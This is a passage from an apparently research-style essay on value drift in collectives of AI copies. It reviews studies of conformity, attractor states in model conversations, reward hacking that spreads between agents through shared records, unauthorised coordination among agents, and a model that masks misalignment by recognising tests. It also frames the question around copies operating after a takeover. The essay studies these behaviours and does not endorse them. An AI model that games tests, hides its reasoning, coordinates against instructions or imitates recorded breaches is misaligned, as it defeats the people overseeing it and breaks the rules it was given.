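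For a collective with frozen weights, the important question is how well training holds up in contexts that developers never imagined. After a takeover, copies might read decades of records written by other copies, with no human user present. No developer has had such records to train on. The results on advice and stories suggest that training a model on the reasons for its values would hold up better than training it only on examples of good conduct, but decades of records are much further from ordinary chats than anything tested so far.

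### Telling a changed value from agreement or role-play

A model may change its answer because its aims have changed. But it may also be agreeing with whoever it is talking to or playing a part that the text suggests, or it may have learned a relevant fact and kept the same values.

GPT-5 may well have been agreeing to please its debate partner, because assistants rarely oppose their users. *Values in the Wild* (2025) analysed real conversations and found that Claude strongly resisted the user's values in only 3.0% of them, usually when the user wanted something that Anthropic's rules forbid. GPT-5 also changed far fewer of its stated beliefs in Geng and colleagues' reading task, where it had no partner to please, than it did after a debate. Agreement may therefore explain part of the debate result, though the two tasks asked about different subjects.

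The carry-over between workers is harder to explain as agreement with the manager, because the agents who read the notes never dealt with the manager who had rejected the work. Role-play explains it easily, since the note describes an ignored worker and the next agent answers the survey as such a worker might. The researchers favour this interpretation but point out that an agent playing a role could still shortlist job applicants or decide insurance claims differently.

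Further tests could distinguish between the explanations if the earlier text stayed in the model's context throughout. Suppose a debate has persuaded a model that breaking a promise is fine whenever it is advantageous.

| Test | If the model was agreeing | If it was playing a role | If its values changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new user argues for keeping promises | It switches sides | It stays in character | It defends its new view |
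| The user says the exercise is over and asks for its real view | It says what the user seems to want | Its old view returns | It repeats its new view |
| An unrelated job gives it a chance to break a promise profitably | It keeps the promise | It breaks the promise only if the job fits the role | It breaks the promise |
| It can delete the debate from its memory before its next job | It does what the user seems to prefer | It has no reason to keep the text | It keeps the text if it wants later copies to share the view |

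No single row is decisive. For example, a stubborn character would also defend its view against a new user, and a model whose values had changed might hide this when asked. The third test is the most informative because it measures conduct without making its purpose obvious. Geng and colleagues' action tests also measured conduct, but they brought up the same issue as the questions.

A model that recognises a test can defeat all four. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become better at noticing that it was being tested. When researchers partly suppressed the internal signal associated with noticing, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%. Reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough to detect misalignment either. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier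 Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes inspecting a model's internal states more important.

A model's own account of its values is also unreliable because it can change with the wording of the question. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "what do you think" and "what does Claude think", and Kutasov and colleagues found this difference even in Claude Opus 4.5.

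## What happens in groups of models that talk and remember

When copies of a model read one another's output, a small shift in one copy's behaviour could grow with each exchange or fade. Researchers have looked for both outcomes in chains of models, conversing pairs and larger groups.

### Chains of answers and stories

Iterated learning can reveal what a language model expects before it sees any evidence. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tried this with GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. In one task, they told the model a man's age and asked it to predict how long he would live. A program then picked a random age between 1 and that prediction, and the model made a new prediction for a man of that age. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps each without changing the model's weights.

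If a model samples from its posterior, such chains should eventually reproduce its prior. GPT-4's chains settled on plausible values for lifespans, film takings and cake baking times, broadly similar to those people give. The lifespan chains settled in about two steps and the film chains in about 11.

In a coin-flipping task, GPT-4 used the outcome of ten flips to predict the number of heads in another 100. Its prediction then set the odds for the next ten flips, and the process repeated. Most chains ended close to all heads or all tails, as if GPT-4 expected most coins to be extremely biased.

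Cui and Yu (2025) showed in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* that a model with no such expectation could produce the same result. If a model always predicts the proportion it has just seen, then after seven heads in ten flips it predicts 70% heads. Ten new flips at that probability might give six heads or nine, and the model's next prediction shifts to match. The count wanders until it reaches zero or ten, and then it stays there. This is random drift, which can also make a gene variant with no effect on survival take over a small population or vanish from it. A chain that starts with seven heads has a 70% chance of ending with all heads, so the outcome depends on the starting point and luck rather than a prior.

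Cui and Yu therefore varied the starting point. GPT-4o mini's coin chains ended in different places depending on where they began, as they would if the model repeated its input. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's chains ended near a fair coin from every starting point. On lifespans, every tested model's chains converged wherever they began. The same model can thus rely on its prior for one question and on the record for another. If values work the same way, a collective's early notes might have a lasting effect on only some of its aims.

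In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed stories and other texts down chains of 50 steps. At each step, a model had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Software scored every version for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty and length.

To look for attractors, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicted a text's final score from its initial score:

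final = I + s × initial

The attractor's position is the score that the line leaves unchanged, I / (1 − s), and its strength is 1 − s. For example, if I is 0.4 and s is 0.2, the attractor is at 0.5 and has a strength of 0.8. A text with a positivity of 0.5 stays at 0.5, while one that starts at −0.5 ends at 0.3. At a strength of zero, the initial differences between texts would stay the same.

Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and texts quickly lost nearly all their toxicity. Attraction was also stronger when models continued a text than when they rephrased it, so the weights had more influence over the result when the task was freer. The attractors' positions varied between models. One step was not enough to predict where a chain would go. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step but much more toxic after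 nine.

However, a straight line can identify only one attractor, and the positivity of texts from the two Llama models clustered around two values. Averaging over two such clusters would hide cases where identical models end up in different places because they started differently.

### Conversations between copies of one model

In a chain, each copy acts once and passes its work on. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) instead studied pairs of models that debated each of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Some pairs were two copies of one model, and others were two different models. Ko and Geiping converted each response into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content and style, then subtracted the average for the topic. The remaining differences mostly reflect how a model talks.

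Debates between copies of the same model began in much the same way across models, but gradually moved into regions typical of each model. Claude Haiku 4.5 often commented on the conversation itself, Grok 4.1 argued the most, and Nemotron agreed intensely. Repeated runs reached similar regions, as did discussions in which neither copy had a side to defend.

Ko and Geiping measured how distinct these regions are with a basin separation score:

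S = (average squared distance from the model's final responses to those of the nearest other model) / (average squared distance from the model's final responses to their own centre)

Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation, but this threshold is too low. The average squared distance between two groups equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres, so two models with the same range of responses would score 2.

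The score resembles FST, the share of variation that lies between groups, because both compare differences between groups with differences within them. If the nearest model has the same spread, a score of S corresponds to an FST of (S − 2) / (S + 2). Gemini's score gives an FST of 0.34, GPT-4o mini's 2.05 gives 0.01, and Qwen 3.5's 2.39 gives 0.09, close to the average cultural FST of 0.08 between neighbouring countries. The conversion fails for the four models that scored below 2, because their nearest neighbours must vary less than they do. The repeated runs are therefore better evidence of model-specific regions than the scores are.

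When two different models debated, each usually moved toward the region its partner reached when debating a copy of itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 27% of the way on average, and Nemotron 59%. GPT-4.1 nano moved furthest, at 67%, but its only reported partner was GPT-4o mini. Claude's partners also began to comment more on the conversation. In a collective of several models, the model that moves least might therefore influence how the others talk the most.

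Each agent filled in a questionnaire about the topic after every turn, and the opinions it reported did not simply follow its style. Copies with no assigned side settled at their model's typical level of support and did not become steadily more extreme. When different models argued assigned sides, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents tended to soften their positions, while Grok remained strongly supportive.

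The best-known attractor appeared when copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other. Anthropic calls it the "spiritual bliss" attractor state in the model's 2025 system card, a report on its testing. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, more than 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages made mostly of symbols. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, the interviewer compares the result to Buddhism or Eastern mysticism.

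Ko and Geiping cite a possible explanation from the writer Scott Alexander, in which each copy replies slightly more warmly than its partner did. If every message were 10% warmer than the last, the twentieth reply would be nearly seven times as warm as the opening message. A tendency too slight to notice in one answer could then dominate a long conversation. The weights would be drawing the pair toward a particular state that a user asking for help with a spreadsheet would never see.

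### Agents with assigned values and memories

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, gave agents values and a memory of earlier conversations. They based 1,238 agents on real respondents to the World Values Survey. Each agent had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. Pairs of agents discussed subjects such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. After each conversation, a summary of the discussion and its apparent effect on the agent's values went into the agent's memory, which it read before its next conversation.

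The researchers simulated 3,895 conversations with each of three models, and another model judged which values the characters expressed. In their first two conversations, only 32% to 45% of the characters clearly expressed the values they had been given, depending on the model. Over their whole history, between 1.9% and 6.4% drifted from where they had started.

Biographical details seem to have caused many of the early failures. In a smaller test without details such as age, country and religion, the share of GPT-4o's characters that expressed their assigned values rose from 44% to 71%. Characters told to be persuasive were also more likely to fail. A model's default way of writing a retired farmer or a persuasive speaker may override an explicit description of the character's values.

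The early failures also made the whole population look as if it had drifted. With Gemma 4 E4B, the smallest of the three models, the share of characters with traditional, survival-oriented values rose from the assigned 10% to 39% by the end. Too few characters changed later to account for this, so most of the rise probably happened at the start. Someone who compared only the instructions with the final result might blame the conversations for a change that came from the weights.

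The low rates of later drift are less reassuring than they look. Each agent had only about six conversations, and Atif and colleagues compared the first two with the complete history, which includes those two. If an agent changed its mind just before its last conversation, five of the six would still express the old view. The agents were also playing characters, so the study didn't measure how firmly a model holds its own values.

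### A social network without socialization

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offers a much larger test. Its more than two million registered agents wrote posts, commented and voted. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for signs that taking part changed the agents.

One study compared the early and late posts of every agent that had written at least ten posts. Most agents changed little, and the most active changed least. Agents were as likely to move away from the network's average as toward it. Votes had no visible effect. An agent's next ten posts were no closer to its popular posts, relative to its unpopular ones, than if the votes had been random. Agents also did not start to write more like the posts they commented on.

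Li and colleagues conclude that frequent interaction alone does not socialize agents. But they measured the similarity of texts, which depends heavily on subject matter. An agent that kept posting about gardening after it lost its respect for other people's property would appear unchanged.

The agents also had no shared memory. An agent that saved nothing from a discussion could not learn from it later, however many replies it received. Li and colleagues link the network's lack of consensus to this lack of shared memory. Moltbook is therefore better evidence about unrelated agents that talk without taking in what the others say than about copies that consult the same records before they act.

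### Majorities that outweigh a model's bias

Agents in other experiments responded strongly to one another when they could see the majority opinion. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) ran groups of 50 copies of one model. At each step, one randomly chosen copy saw the opinions of all the others and picked one of two options. The copies kept no memory of earlier steps.

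Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, a single formula usually fitted the choices well. Let m run from −1, when everyone holds the second opinion, to 1, when everyone holds the first. The chance that a copy picks the first is:

P = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own bias toward the first opinion.

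Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. A copy that sees an even split picks the first opinion 60% of the time. If more than about 40% of a large group begin with that opinion, nearly everyone ends up holding it. If fewer do, only about 4% end up holding it, even though every copy is biased in its favour. If h rises to 0.3, nearly everyone ends up holding the first opinion, whatever the starting split. The models of human conformity have the same kind of threshold, and here it appears in real language models.

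Groups of Gemma 3 27B copies that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" moved to self-identification. When 90% of each group started with biological sex classification, nearly all the groups stayed with it. But groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always ended with renewable energy. De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on an opinion that goes against its model's own bias, whether or not that opinion would harm anyone.

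A temporary influence can have a lasting effect on such a group. In one run on the question about sex and gender, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their minds, which moved the other 50 to the opposite opinion. The group kept that opinion after the 35 had left. The remaining agents had no memory of them but still saw the majority they had created. On the question about energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

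The copies gave no reasons and did no work, so they were only stating opinions, with nothing at stake. The results still matter for a collective because they show that a frozen model can have a real bias that does not determine what a group of its copies settles on.

### How cheating spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured agents' behavior instead of their opinions. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions told agents not to bypass tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it wrote code designed to pass the faulty test anyway.

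When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the 17 experiments.

| Situation | Agents that cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The record shows an accepted cheat | 94% | 4% if it shows only honest work |
| The record shows a cheat whose acceptance an audit reversed | 68% | 96% if the acceptance stands |
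| A neighbour in a network of 256 agents has cheated | 44% | 2% if no neighbour has |
| A new problem in the same conversation, after an accepted cheat | 70% | 32% after an empty record |
| A new problem for a fresh agent with the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% after an empty record |

Part of the effect came from what agents believed was allowed. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they were told, in one sentence, that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Without that sentence, agents whose record was also empty cheated in 4 of 68. A cheat in the record also showed agents a method that worked, which may be why rejecting cheats gave only partial protection. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that later saw one still cheated.

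The weights mattered too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A collective made of that model would not have copied this example, though it might have copied others.

It is less clear how long the effect lasts. It carried over to a new problem within one conversation, but it almost disappeared when a fresh agent had only the first agent's notes. The remaining gap, between 39% and 32%, could be due to chance with 168 agents in each condition. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. So the experiments show that cheating can spread quickly while agents can see an example of it, but they don't show that the example leaves agents more willing to cheat afterwards.

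Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially if they came early. After one warning, 20% of agents cheated when the recorded cheat had no label, but 82% did when it was labeled as accepted by the system. To keep a rule, a collective would therefore need to challenge the first breach before it was recorded as a success.

Something similar may happen outside planned experiments. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes incidents from 2026 in which groups of agents coordinated without permission and some agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. It is unclear how strongly the behaviour spread.

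Ideas can also outlast the conversation in which an agent encounters them. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) designed ideas that encouraged agents to pass them on through messages and memory files. Some spread along chains of agents that lost their context after every meeting. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all the spread.

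Ideas often changed as they spread. When agents restated an idea in their own words, it tended to become milder and more acceptable to them, even when it kept spreading just as well. This looks like attraction toward what the weights favour. Some ideas kept their content over many steps, mainly because they led agents to copy text word for word. Exact records can therefore preserve harmful ideas as well as good ones.

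### Why style can stay stable while conduct spreads

A habit of speech can appear in every sentence, so a model's weights can restore it many times within one conversation. A decision about whether to cheat may come up once in a hundred tasks, and a single precedent may determine the choice. A bank clerk who starts taking bribes because coworkers do may still talk about football in the same tone as before, and a measure like the one Li and colleagues used would then detect no change.

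New beliefs could also explain the cheating without any change in values. Suppose a model's aim is to produce work that its supervisor will accept. With no other information, it treats the written rule as the best guide to what the supervisor wants. A record of accepted cheats is evidence that the supervisor doesn't care about the rule, so the same aim leads to different behaviour. For GPT-4.1, one of the models Vaid tested, a note acknowledging that the test was faulty cut copying from 86% to 44%. This fits the explanation, because agents learned from the note that passing the test was not a sign of good work.

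The balance between bias and conformity also differs from question to question. According to De Marzo and colleagues, one more example has little effect when a model has a strong bias but a large effect when the group is near a threshold. GPT-5.6 Luna was evidently easily swayed on faulty tests, while Claude Opus 5.5 was not. A model could be as firm about cruelty as Opus was about faulty tests and still be easily swayed on whether an old promise covers a new situation.

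People who had made an agreement with a collective would care how it behaved, even if its values had not changed. If the copies had records of several broken agreements that turned out well, later copies might break others while sincerely endorsing honesty. Each breach would add another precedent, and the copies judging whether it was acceptable would have read about the earlier ones.

### What short runs and assigned roles leave open

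The longest chain in Perez and colleagues' experiments had 50 steps, and Vaid's networks ran for five rounds on each problem. A collective could take thousands of steps in a year.

Short runs cannot show whether slow drift will continue. Suppose that in every six conversations, 2% of the agents that still have their original values change them, and none change back. After 600 conversations, 87% of all agents would have changed. But if the first 2% were the only agents close to changing, the total would still be about 2%. Both cases look the same after six conversations, which is roughly where Atif and colleagues stopped.

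Assigned roles also make the results hard to interpret. Ko and Geiping gave most of their debaters a side, and Atif and colleagues gave their agents a biography and a set of values. An agent that keeps its role may only be following instructions. If it drops the role, it may be returning to tendencies set by its weights, so a failure to hold assigned values could even be a sign of stability. Neither result shows what aims copies would develop without assigned roles.

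The experimenters also controlled the records. Vaid's software determined what entered the team record, and Atif and colleagues fixed the format of each summary. In a collective, the copies would choose what to save, trust and delete.

A more direct test would run the earlier thought experiment about promises, giving opposite notebooks to different groups of copies of one frozen model. The agents would have real work and no assigned characters, and they could edit their shared memory over thousands of steps. Researchers would periodically check whether a copy that had read the memory broke a promise when doing so brought a large benefit.

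The weights would be determining the outcome if all the groups came to behave alike, and the early notes would be if the groups kept behaving differently. The groups might also converge on conduct that was recommended in neither notebook and that the model never showed when it worked alone, as the copies of Claude Opus 4 did in their conversations. The weights would then tightly limit the collective's aims, but a single copy's aims on the first day would not be enough to predict the collective's.
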